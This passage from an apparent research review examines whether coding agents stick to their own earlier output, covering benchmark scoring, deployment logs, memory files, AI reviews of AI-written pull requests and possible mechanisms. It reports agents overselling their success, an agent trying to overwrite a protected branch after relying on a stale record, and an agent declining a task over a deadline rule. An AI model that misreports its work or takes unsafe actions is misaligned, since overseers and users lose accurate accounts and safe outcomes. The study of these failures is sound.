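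That looks like strong evidence that agents do worse on their own code. Shen and colleagues conclude that the accumulated state of the project drives much of the decline. But the two scores follow different rules. An attempt at the multi-round test ends at the first failed round, and every later round counts as a failure although the agent never tries it. Each agent gets four attempts, and a round counts as passed if any attempt passed it. If *r*(*a*, *i*) is 1 when attempt *a* passes round *i* and 0 otherwise, the score for a task with *N* rounds is

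(1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₐ *r*(*a*, *i*).

The single-round test gives one attempt at each round, and a failure in one round has no effect on the next.

If an agent has a 75% chance of passing any round, no matter who wrote the earlier code, its single-round score is 75%. In one multi-round attempt, its chance of passing round *k* is 0.75^*k*, because it must also pass every earlier round. Over nine rounds, about the average length of a task, that chance averages 31%. With four attempts, the score rises to about 65% if the attempts succeed or fail independently, but stays at 31% if they always fail at the same round. The multi-round score could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 44 points below the single-round score even if the agent's own code did no harm.

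The last column of the table applies this calculation to five of the agents.

| Agent | Single round, reference code | Multiple rounds, own code | Expected from the scoring rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% | 33–69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 30–64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% | 37–74% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 36.2% | 19–45% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.1% | 4.6% | 9–23% |

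The first four results fall within the expected range. The calculation crudely treats all rounds as equally hard and all tasks as equally long, but it shows that the gap alone is not evidence that the agent's own code did harm. Qwen3.5 scored below its range. Weak agents often failed near the start of a task, where they had little code of their own to build on, so the first rounds may have been harder for them than the average round.

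Shen and colleagues offer two further arguments. The first is that the single-round score stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8 while the multi-round score kept falling. But under these rules a task's multi-round score cannot rise from one round to the next, because passing a round requires having passed all earlier ones.

The other argument is that agents could solve 57.0% of the failed rounds when they started from the reference code. This figure covers 21,234 failed rounds, but the logs contain only 3,657 runs, each of which stopped at its first failure. More than four in five of the rounds counted as failures must therefore be ones the agent never attempted. Even in round 1, where both tests start from the same files, agents solved 15% of the failed rounds when tested from the reference code, presumably because of chance differences between attempts.

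The published rates for each round allow a fairer comparison. All 26 tasks have at least five rounds, and the share of cases in which at least one attempt was still passing fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 36.4%, 26.9%, 22.8% and 21.3% in the next four. So 78% of the cases that passed round 1 also passed round 2, and the rates for rounds 3 to 5, again counting only cases that had passed the round before, were 74%, 85% and 93%. These rates are higher than the single-round scores, so they give no sign that agents fail unusually often when building on their own code that has passed its tests. They don't show that working on one's own code helps either, since the cases that got this far involved stronger agents and easier tasks, and often had several attempts left.

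A benchmark that let agents continue after a failure would have a different problem, because a broken function from an earlier task could make a later task fail no matter who wrote the function. Orlanski and colleagues cite EvoClaw, in which pass rates fell from 80% on isolated tasks to 38% when the agents' code carried over.

Shen and colleagues labelled failures by cause, which provides more direct evidence on deference. In 72.3% of the labelled failures, the agent had failed to implement something the user asked for. In 14.9%, the agent's program still showed the old behaviour after the user had reversed an earlier decision. In the checksum task, this would mean the program kept writing the "blake2b" field after the user had replaced it. Keeping the old behaviour might be self-anchoring, since the new request is clear evidence against it, but the agent could also have overlooked one of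 several places in the code that needed changing.

Shen and colleagues also report that, in the first three rounds, agents passed 43.2% of rounds that only added something, 31.9% of those with a correction and 25.0% of those with a reversal. This gap doesn't show reluctance to revise either, because first rounds rarely contain anything to correct and have the highest pass rate under the benchmark's rules. In rounds 4 to 6, the three kinds of round had almost the same pass rate.

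### Giving an agent someone else's repository

A direct test would give an agent either its own repository or an equally good one by another author, and then make the same request. Neither benchmark does this. EvoCode-Bench's single-round test uses reference code by a different author, but that code is also known to be correct, and the agent starts without the long conversation.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests the same later request on human code, agent code that has passed verification, and agent code that hasn't. It then adds a condition in which the faulty code is repaired. Comparing the two kinds of agent code shows how much damage earlier errors do. The comparison between human code and verified agent code changes the author while still requiring the code to work.

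That second comparison still can't isolate the effect of authorship, because two programs that pass the same tests may differ in length, duplication and structure. Agent code in SlopCodeBench was about twice as eroded as human code, so an agent might do better on human code only because it is easier to extend. The researchers make "verification, not authorship" the main variable. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) examines code quality separately by giving the same agent the same task in cleaner and messier versions of a repository.

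SlopCodeBench already has most of what is needed to test directly whether a model treats its own code differently from another model's. Fifteen models have attempted the same problems, and the tests accept any program that behaves correctly. A researcher could stop GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 after the second checkpoint of the search tool, choose a solution from each that pass the same tests and have similar length and erosion, and have each model add the structural search to both. If a model rewrote as little of the other's code as of its own, its small edits would reflect how it treats existing code in general.

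In such a test, the model would read the files as tool output without an author's name, so it could favour its own work only by recognising it or finding its style familiar. Adding a project history that names an author, correctly in some runs and falsely in others, would show whether the name itself has an effect.

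## Records from deployed coding assistants and long-running agents

Many coding tools log what the user asked for and what the agent did, and some developers keep lists of their agents' mistakes. These records can show that a failure happens outside experiments and how it unfolds. For example, a log might show that an agent read an old note, acted on it and carried on after a test contradicted it. But the records come from ordinary use, where nobody changes the author's name or prepares a second repository for comparison.

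Deployment records can't show that a note caused an action, because there is no second run without the note. They also can't give a failure rate unless someone has counted the occasions on which the failure could have occurred. Suppose a log contains 40 cases of an agent acting on an outdated note. If the agent relied on its notes 80 times, they were outdated half the time, and it should have checked more often. If it relied on them 4,000 times, they were outdated 1% of the time, well below the 8% break-even point in the booking example.

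Automatically searching logs for the failure is also difficult. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) reports a search of 72,562 coding-agent records for four patterns, such as an agent repeating the same edit after a failed test. The researchers concluded that these patterns were not an adequate test for failures caused by the context. An agent that doesn't reopen a file may be using what it read earlier, or may have lost track of the file or taken a different approach, and the log looks the same in each case.

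A record may also show the wrong author for a message. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 unaltered agent records and found 33 that could mislead a reader. Most of the 33 lacked some of the agent's tool calls. In some, the harness had stored its own messages under the assistant role, as if the model had written them.

### Outdated information in real coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs along with their code. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The researchers warn that these developers are early adopters and may not resemble other users.

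In *StateWise*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 of these sessions and looked for cases where outdated information had misled an agent. They had a model search for chains with four parts: an earlier fact about the project, a later action that depended on it, evidence that contradicted it, and a visible consequence, such as a failed task or a correction from the user. In the paper's example, a stored record lists a code branch as unprotected. Someone has since protected the branch, but the agent relies on this record and tries to overwrite the branch's history.

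The model proposed 60 chains, but the researchers kept 40 after a fairly basic check of the cited turns and their order. The audit can't show how many real cases the model missed.

One session can contain several chains, so the 40 chains may come from fewer than 40% of sessions. The count also can't be used to work out how often old information was invalid when agents reused it, because reuse that went well doesn't form a chain. A chain can involve any earlier fact, whether the agent worked it out, the user stated it or a tool returned it. For example, if a user said in the morning that the branch was unprotected and then protected it at noon, an agent that mistakenly relied on the earlier statement that afternoon would still be counted.

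The audit is therefore evidence that agents in real use keep acting on information after contrary evidence has appeared. Self-anchoring means doing this with information the agent produced itself. Showing that would require sorting the chains by source and counting, for each source, how often agents relied on facts that were still right.

An experiment in the same paper tests the causal step, which the audit can't test. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 150 coding tasks with a set of stored records, and the researchers changed or removed one record while keeping everything else the same.

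| The record | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

One wrong record halved the success rate. Removing it prevented most of the unsafe actions but left the agent without information it needed. The researchers' remedy, StateWise, finds which records affect the proposed action by changing or removing one at a time and having the agent plan again. It then checks those records against the project or asks the developer, and stores the correction.

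The agent did better with a wrong record and StateWise than with a correct record alone, so correcting the record cannot explain all of the improvement. Some of it may come from the answers StateWise got from a simulated developer. A simpler remedy, telling the agent to inspect the project and refresh its information, did much worse. In a separate set of 150 tasks with wrong records, the agent given this instruction refreshed something in 105 tasks and succeeded in 42.0% of the 150, compared with 88.7% with StateWise.

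### When agents revise their code and what they report

In the SWE-chat logs, on average, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, or 65.4% excluding code that the agent itself had overwritten. These figures imply that agents overwrote a little under a tenth of their own code. According to Baumann and colleagues, they typically did so after the user objected and told them to reimplement something.

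This resembles Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, in which models kept a visible answer until someone contradicted it. But an agent in an ordinary session may get little evidence that its code is wrong unless the user objects, and the logs don't show how much of the code it left alone needed changing. Users objected after about 46% of prompts, so the agents had many occasions to revise.

Baumann and colleagues also cite an analysis by the research lab Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. False reports of success were far more common in Xu and colleagues' calendar experiment, but they were counted as a share of failed runs, whereas the 1.8% is a share of all sessions, most of which went reasonably well.

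### Three proposals for a subsystem that already existed

An agent can also pay too little attention to earlier work. Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, describes eight months of work, almost all of it through Claude Code, on a 633,000-line simulation engine. Early in the project, in each of three consecutive sessions, the agent proposed building a subsystem that was already in the codebase but unused, even though the relevant design documents were in its context every time.

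In the booking example, this would be like the agent reading a description of the time-zone module and then offering to write that module. Helwig interprets the incident as the agent failing to use information it had. The documents might also have been ambiguous, since a design document can describe a system in detail without making clear whether anyone has built it. We can't tell from the report of the incident which explanation is right.

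The proposals stopped after two changes. Helwig added a rule that the agent must consult an inventory before proposing new infrastructure, and had the harness insert a warning when a request resembled something that already existed. Helwig made both changes during ordinary development and doesn't claim to know which of them helped.

Advice that prevents one of these failures can encourage the other. An agent told to distrust old notes may rebuild what it already has, while one told to build on existing work may trust an outdated note. To address this, Helwig ranks sources in order of priority: running code and live output, facts established in the current session, documents and memory, and finally what the model learned in training. Under this ranking, the agent should use facts from the current session without rederiving them, but must check a claim from an old document before acting on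 it, for instance by searching the code for a function the document names.

The ranking doesn't consider how likely a claim is to be wrong, so it will sometimes require checks that are unnecessary under the rule for checking earlier work. But searching the code takes seconds, so a search is worthwhile even when the claim is unlikely to be wrong. A search would also have revealed the unused subsystem, so in this case the same quick check helps prevent both failures.

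Helwig's memory system extracted 154 decisions and 186 dead ends (approaches tried and abandoned) from the transcripts. Only 59 of the decisions and 47 of the dead ends survived review. The agent usually did the review, and Helwig then checked it in batches. An agent that approved its own notes too readily would presumably have kept more, although Helwig's checks may account for some of the rejections. Some rejected entries may have been true but not worth keeping.

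The project has unusually complete telemetry, which recorded 85 failures in 78,933 runs of the scripts that operate the memory. These figures measure whether the memory software worked, but not how often the agent used a memory correctly. There was also no comparable project without the memory system.

### State files that agents read and write

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) is a report from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen agents, each with its own role. At the start of a session, an agent loads a file describing the current state of its work, and it updates the file at the end. Nine of these files had grown to between 9 and 122 kilobytes.

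The business emptied the state files of two agents. In the session when it emptied one agent's file, that agent confidently gave an outdated line from the file as an answer three times. Each time, only checking the original source corrected the error. The old text was presumably still in the agent's context, so emptying the file could not help until the next session.

Another agent began each session by reading its status file, which had turned into a log of its mistakes over about twenty sessions. The person running the system repeatedly noticed that this agent was hesitant and defensive. The report suggests a loop in which the agent reads about its mistakes, acts more tentatively, gets corrected for that, and adds the correction to the file. If so, a record of earlier work can also make an agent doubt itself too much.

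The evidence for this loop is weak. The business ran no sessions without the log for comparison, and the report acknowledges that it measured the size of the files rather than any harm. Frequent corrections within a session could make an agent tentative even if it had not read a log of earlier corrections. A simple test would be to start the same agent on the same tasks with and without the log.

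Emptying files also had side effects. One agent's state file shrank to 2 kilobytes, but its status file had meanwhile grown to 66 kilobytes and referred to 144 past sessions. The business now moves lasting lessons elsewhere before deleting anything so that they aren't lost, but fourteen lessons still piled up in a slot meant for temporary storage.

### How a correct count became wrong

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) documents one failure from the original error to a test of the remedy. Three agent tools worked every day on a private repository of notes and scripts. The repository contained "skills", instruction files that an agent loads for particular tasks, and its documentation stated the number of skills in several places.

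The error began when an agent added a skill but updated only some of the skill counts in the documentation. The other counts had been correct until then, and nothing failed when they became wrong. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had added a check on 24 September 2026 for files that must change together, but it didn't cover these counts. After they turned out to be wrong, a new check followed on 3 October. It counts the skills on disk and rejects any commit that leaves a different number in the documentation.

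To test the check, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the repository to its state just before the fix and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 add the skill again, three times with the new check and three times without. The agent left one or two wrong counts in every run without the check. In two of the runs with it, the check rejected the first commit and printed the lines at fault and the true number, and the agent then corrected every count. In the third, the agent declined the task because another rule required it to postpone optional work when a deadline was near.

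Five completed runs is a small sample (*p* = 0.10), but the sequence of events is clear. The agent may not have been deferring to the lines it left unchanged, since it may never have read them. The runs do show how a statement that was true when written can become false and stay in a project, where a later session might trust it. The agent easily corrected the counts once the check had identified the lines.

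In the same repository, an agent quoted a design decision from the project log although a newer entry had reversed it, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a rule to read the newest entry first. Given a reconstructed version of the request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the newest entry first in all six runs, with or without the rule. Newer models may no longer make this mistake, but the original incidents involved other models, and the reconstructed request may have lacked whatever caused the error.

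Over six weeks, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures, of which 48 (41%) were outdated documentation. That count depends heavily on how hard someone looked, since 35 of the 48 came from a single day when two models audited the whole repository. Without that day, the share is 13 of 83, or 16%.

The audits test how well a model in a new session finds outdated statements. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran the monthly audit three times with each of three models, on a copy of the repository containing 47 real outdated statements and 20 planted errors.

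| Model | Real outdated statements found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 83.3% |

All three models found planted errors far more often than real ones. This supports the suspicion that Song's planted errors overstate how well a fresh session catches natural mistakes, although the errors here were in documentation rather than code. Even the results for real errors may be too favourable, because an earlier audit by a model had already found 22 of the 47.

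How often the audits found a contradicted statement depended largely on where the contradicting evidence was. Across all nine runs, they found 30 of the 37 statements that another current file contradicted, but only two of the five that only the project's change history contradicted. The reviewers missed far more problems than they falsely reported, as at least 93% of the problems reported in each run were real.

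### AI reviews of AI-written pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of a project. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub that one AI product wrote and the same or another AI product reviewed. The same product reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 that had both kinds of review. The table shows the average number of review comments for the four products with enough reviews of both kinds.

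| Reviewer | Comments on other products' code | Comments on its own product's code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | +58% |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | −2% |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | +65% |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | +64% |

Three of the four products left more comments on their own code than on other code, and Codex left about the same number on both. A simple bias against criticising their own code should have led to fewer comments on it.

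Comment counts don't rule out leniency about serious bugs. A reviewer who leaves eight comments about variable names might miss the bug that sends customers the wrong time, while another finds it and leaves only that comment. More comments may also mean that the code was longer or worse. Pombal and colleagues measured leniency using a list of known defects, which public pull requests don't have.

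Most of the reviews in the two groups had similar numbers of comments, despite the difference in averages. If one Copilot-reviewed pull request is picked at random from each group, the chances that the same-product one has more or fewer comments than the other differ by only 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean no overlap between the groups. The higher average comes mainly from a minority of same-product pull requests with very many comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't match the two groups for size, programming language or project, so they draw no conclusion about the cause.

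Sorting the comments by type doesn't solve the problem. CodeRabbit, which only reviews code, labels its comments by category, such as "potential issue", "refactor suggestion" and "nitpick". It labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as refactor suggestions, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb don't treat the categories as a scale of severity, because CodeRabbit assigns them itself and nobody has checked them against real defects.

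Companies also design their reviewers to comment on different things. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes reviews "focused on serious issues" that follow each project's guidance. That may help explain why Codex averaged less than one comment per pull request while Amazon Q left between five and eight. A low count can therefore reflect the product's instructions rather than its assessment of the code.

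Finally, knowing which products wrote and reviewed a pull request doesn't establish whether the same model did both, because one product may run several models and two products may share one. Copilot wrote and reviewed about 80% of the same-product pull requests, so the result depends largely on how one company combines its models.

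## Why models might keep to their own earlier output

An agent that leaves its old time-zone module alone might be continuing the text in its context, copying its earlier turns, or skipping a check that is usually unnecessary. The cause matters because the remedies differ. For instance, hiding the author's name would not stop an agent from copying its earlier turns. At least five explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right. An agent could copy an old tool call for one reason and overrate an old patch for another.

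### Continuing the text so far

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Text usually continues in the direction it started, so a model trained to predict text will tend to produce words that fit what it has already written.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, describe this as Bayesian inference over whole responses. For a prompt *I* and a possible response *s*,

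*P*(*s* | *I*) ∝ *P*(*I* | *s*) × *P*(*s*).

Here *P*(*s*) is how likely the response was before the model read the prompt, given what the model learned in training about that kind of task. *P*(*I* | *s*) is how well the prompt fits the response. The researchers assume that a model interprets text written by people with less certainty than text of the kind it generates. *P*(*s*) therefore has a lot of influence early in a response, and the context gains influence as the model's own text accumulates in it.

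Suppose the booking agent could respond to the bug report by fixing either the email template or the time-zone module. Its training makes the template response three times as likely as the module response, but the report fits the module response twice as well, so the odds are 3:2 for the template, or 60%. The agent then writes "The template formats the hour", which adds no evidence about the bug but is four times as likely to appear in a template response. The odds rise to 12:2, or 86%, and a second sentence of the same kind raises them to 24:1, or 96%.

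However, the account also allows the opposite result, which Yan and colleagues emphasise. They expect the model's own text to make its reading of the request more certain. If the report came to favour the module by eight to one instead of two to one, the odds of the template response would fall to 3:8, or a 27% chance, and the model would have recovered from a false start. The account can't predict self-anchoring in a particular task unless it specifies which effect is larger.

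The researchers tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, each model listed 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. As the list grew, the model's internal state better predicted a number it would write a few tokens later, which the researchers interpret as closer adherence to a plan. But the models always chose the most probable token, which can make small models repeat patterns, and repetition would also make later numbers easier to predict.

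In the other experiment, the models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and then a list of 64 numbers they had produced themselves. When the curve was centred on 10, Llama's first new number was more accurate after its own list, averaging 9.4 compared with −1.9 after the real sample. Across seven centres, though, Llama's first number after its own list was significantly closer to the centre in three cases and significantly further from it in two. Qwen showed no significant difference. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ for free text.

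Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that errors in the context lead to further errors in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

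To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. They scored each turn by whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so a wrong total inherited from an earlier turn didn't count as a new mistake. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and they found that larger models were no less prone to it.

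This is evidence that the content of the history matters, not only its length. The model may have continued a pattern of unreliable answers, but the result doesn't show it keeping to a particular answer, since every turn required a new total. The model also didn't need to have written the earlier answers for this to happen, because the researchers had inserted them.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may weaken its tendency to continue the text. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped. When models didn't reason first, telling them to verify their answers didn't eliminate the effect, but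 deleting earlier turns reduced it.

The difficulty of each step may matter too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter stayed reliable where the running total failed, and points out that the counter only required adding one.

If models keep to their earlier output only because they tend to continue the text they are given, that text should influence them equally whoever wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues' authorship experiment is evidence against this, though its prompts differed in more than the author's name.

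### Imitating earlier turns

Models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that a model mistakenly treats its own earlier turns as such examples and imitates them even when they are bad. This explanation requires the text to be where the model would treat it as an example, whereas continuation could happen with any text.

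Some of their evidence comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it produces a new one. When a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it gave unusual weight to tokens around the tenth position of its earlier replies. The researchers call this pattern diagonal attention and associate it with a behaviour they call conversational inertia. They don't claim to have proved that one causes the other.

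A maze experiment tested the behaviour directly. Every run began at the same point with the same goal, but the researchers wrote four earlier moves into the history. These either led towards the agent's position (left, left, up, up) or went back and forth (right, left, right, left). Agents with the back-and-forth history did much worse over the next 60 steps, even when the harness kept only the six most recent rounds and the planted moves soon disappeared. By then the agent had presumably made similar moves of its own, which were still in the history.

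Clearing the history at intervals helped more than the six-round window. In "clip context", the harness lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then deletes all but the latest round. After the bad start, agents scored 32.8 with this method and 3.1 with the six-round window.

The table shows average scores across eight kinds of task, including games, household tasks and online shopping.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Summaries | Clip context |
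|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

Clipping the context worked about as well as summarizing it, or better. Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries help mainly because they remove old turns, not because of their content. But clearing the history also removes tool results and shortens the context, so the scores don't isolate the effect of imitation. Old turns can also be useful, since GPT-4o mini did best on the household and shopping tasks with its full history.

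The researchers also trained models to resist inertia. For the same situation, they generated one action with a long history and another with a short one, then trained the model to prefer the second. They didn't need to know which action was better. The training reduced diagonal attention in Qwen by about 11% and raised its score with clip context from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama gained only 0.6 points.

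*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which users add or correct information. In its example, a user asks for travel advice, and the assistant suggests a ride-hailing service. When the user's budget changes, the assistant sticks to that plan and suggests spending time looking for a carpool, even though the user is in a hurry.

Researchers had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer resembled the model's previous reply. The ratings were mostly high, and their distribution was almost the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. The researchers call this contextual inertia and describe it as indiscriminate, because the model keeps to bad reasoning about as closely as to good reasoning. GPT-4o also attributed more than 70% to 90% of the wrong answers to earlier replies. The sample contained only problems that the model could usually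 solve when it received all the information at once, so most of these failures probably weren't due to inability. However, GPT-4o's labels are opinions about the cause and don't establish what would have happened without the earlier reply.

Their remedy uses the model's ability to answer when everything is in one message. During training, the reward for a final answer is

*R* = *R*ᵥ + *α* × *R*ₛ,

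where *R*ᵥ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *R*ₛ is how likely the original model would have been to write that answer after seeing all the information at once, and *α* is a small weight. After training, final answers still closely resembled good earlier replies but were less similar to bad ones. This is what trust based on evidence should look like.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a reward for answers resembling those it gives when the whole problem is in one message. Its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 85.7% on maths problems given in pieces and from 66.9% to 82.2% on problems with corrections. Standard reinforcement learning, without this reward, still reached 80.3% and 83.6%. So a model can learn to depart from its earlier replies largely by being rewarded for correct answers in conversations where it must do so.

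If models keep to their earlier output because they imitate their previous assistant turns, the same text should have much less influence in a file or a user message. Khullar and colleagues found such a drop when models rated patches. In Verma's repair experiments, however, small models stayed close to a failed program that was part of the prompt, so copying doesn't require an assistant turn.

### Few examples of speakers correcting themselves

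Most writers correct their mistakes before they publish, and the example conversations used to train assistants tend to contain good answers. Such text therefore has many examples of people correcting someone else but few of people stopping in the middle of an answer to correct themselves. A model trained on it may learn to object to a user's error but carry on after its own.

Tsui proposed this explanation for the self-correction blind spot. It fits the finding that adding "Wait" restored most of the missing corrections, since in ordinary writing that word often comes just before a change of mind. It also fits the finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot, since their training rewards them for reaching a right answer even after a mistake.

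Neither result shows that the training data is the cause, because reasoning models differ from others in many ways. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems, include corrections in the training data for only one, and then plant errors in the output of both. Kang and colleagues ran a similar test with discouraging results, as models trained on texts with more reflection gained very little from later corrections. However, they measured corrections of natural errors rather than planted ones, and many of those errors may have been beyond the model's ability to fix.

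Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal model. It represents the model's internal state at token *t* as a vector *h*ₜ, with

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, earlier tokens).

A matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small error in the state at one token changes the state at the next. Multiplying these matrices over *T* tokens gives *F*, which describes how the error has changed by the end. The spectral radius *ρ* of *F* is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, when *F* is applied repeatedly, errors die out if *ρ* is below 1, and some persist or grow if it is above 1. The paper's central theorem is that a blind spot exists exactly when *ρ* is at least 1.

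The model assumes that each matrix *J*ₜ has a bounded effect, that *F* has a single largest eigenvalue, and that *f* is differentiable. It also assumes that the state passes from token to token as in the equation above. This assumption does not fit transformers well, and most language models are transformers. In a transformer, this kind of addition takes place between the layers that process a single token, and information from earlier tokens arrives through attention.

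A more basic problem is that the proof assumes the difference it is supposed to explain. It treats a user's error as text and the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state, but in Tsui's experiment both were planted text. The proof also assumes that a model can detect errors that die out but not errors that grow.

In the theorem about "Wait", a correction word works if its strength *κ* is above (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*), but the proof requires *κ* to be below that value. The model also predicts a blind spot only when *ρ* is at least 1, which makes the threshold zero or negative, so any word with a positive strength would work. To show that "Wait" clears the threshold, the paper uses *ρ* = 0.95, a value at which the model predicts no blind spot.

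Petrova and Vejsiu report values of *ρ* above 1 for two models trained mainly on example answers and below 1 for two trained with reinforcement learning. This matches the expected pattern, but four models are too few to show that the training caused it. The paper also states without proof that error-free training data raises *ρ*, a claim needed to connect the mathematics to this explanation.

### Training towards a consistent assistant

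After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to behave as an assistant, often using conversations and people's preferences between replies. People may rate a reply lower if it contradicts the previous one for no visible reason. If so, this training could teach a model to stand by whatever the assistant has already said. Chen and colleagues write that models prefer "to maintain consistency" with earlier reasoning, but this describes the behaviour and isn't evidence that assistant training caused it.

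The best evidence that models stand by the assistant's words comes from experiments on the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer placed there, even one they wouldn't have chosen. But models that were only continuing the text would show the same result if people rarely contradict themselves in ordinary writing.

A general preference for consistency does not easily explain other results. GPT-4o kept almost every answer it could see when nobody objected, but abandoned most of them when told the opposite. Such a preference should have made it keep its answers both times, unless training to agree with users was stronger. Most of the models Khullar and colleagues tested also judged essays more harshly when the essays appeared to be their own.

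Comparing the same model before and after assistant training would show more clearly whether that training is responsible. If it is, putting an answer in the assistant's turn should have little effect before the training and a larger effect afterwards. If the effect is already there before the training, it must come from something earlier.

### Saving effort

Relying on earlier work is often sensible, so models' tendency to do it may need no special explanation. Training that rewards finished tasks and discourages long answers would favour this habit without the agent having to weigh the trade-offs itself.

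Nakayashiki's experiment with limited checks supports this, because agents usually checked the outdated ban once they could open enough sources. But those memories were inherited notes rather than the agents' own conclusions.

How useful a model's earlier work is depends on the task. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced all the assistant's earlier replies in real chatbot conversations with a placeholder. In the main test, the next reply was modestly worse, so the earlier replies had been of some use.

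Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, made a similar change in conversations where the user reveals a task piece by piece. They replaced every earlier reply from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 6.9 points with the single word and 6.8 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original replies. The gain therefore came from removing the replies' content rather than from shortening the context. In these tasks the early replies are often guesses made without all the facts, so relying on them is riskier.

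The researchers also edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations where revealing the task in pieces had lowered the score. In 63.7% of them, at least one edit raised the score. That figure probably overstates how often a single reply caused the drop, because they tried about six edits per conversation and some would raise the score by chance. On average, 57.6% of the edits in a conversation made no difference to the score.

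Saving effort doesn't explain why models keep to their earlier output when checking takes no effort. In Xu and colleagues' calendar experiment, agents often used a field's old name even though the tool definition they had received listed the new one. GPT-5 had to read and rate a patch in every condition of Khullar and colleagues' study, so saving effort can't easily explain why it was more lenient when the patch was in its own turn. If agents do keep to earlier output to save effort, they should check more when an error would do more harm. An experiment could vary how harmful an error would be while keeping the work and the label the same.

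### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how four changes should affect a model's attachment to earlier work. "Tested" means an experiment made roughly that change on its own, "partly" means an experiment made it but changed other things too, and "untested" means none of the studies discussed so far made it.

| Explanation | Author label changes | Session is fresh | Earlier text is paraphrased | Work is another's |
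|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | No change (tested, mixed results) | Remains while the work is visible (partly, mixed) | Weaker (partly, fits) | No change (partly, mixed) |
| Imitation of turns | No change unless the text moves to another turn (tested, mixed) | Mostly disappears (partly, mixed) | Weaker (partly, fits) | No change if it is in the assistant's turn (partly, mixed) |
| Few self-corrections in training | Weaker if the text moves to another speaker's turn (partly, fits) | Weaker (partly, mixed) | No change (untested) | No change if it is in the assistant's turn (partly, mixed) |
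| Consistent assistant | Weaker if someone else gets the credit (tested, mixed) | Weaker (partly, mixed) | No change (untested) | No change if labelled as the model's own (partly, mixed) |
| Economy | No change if both authors seem equally reliable (partly, unclear) | More checking if signs of earlier tests are lost (untested) | No change if the evidence remains (untested) | No change if equally reliable (untested) |

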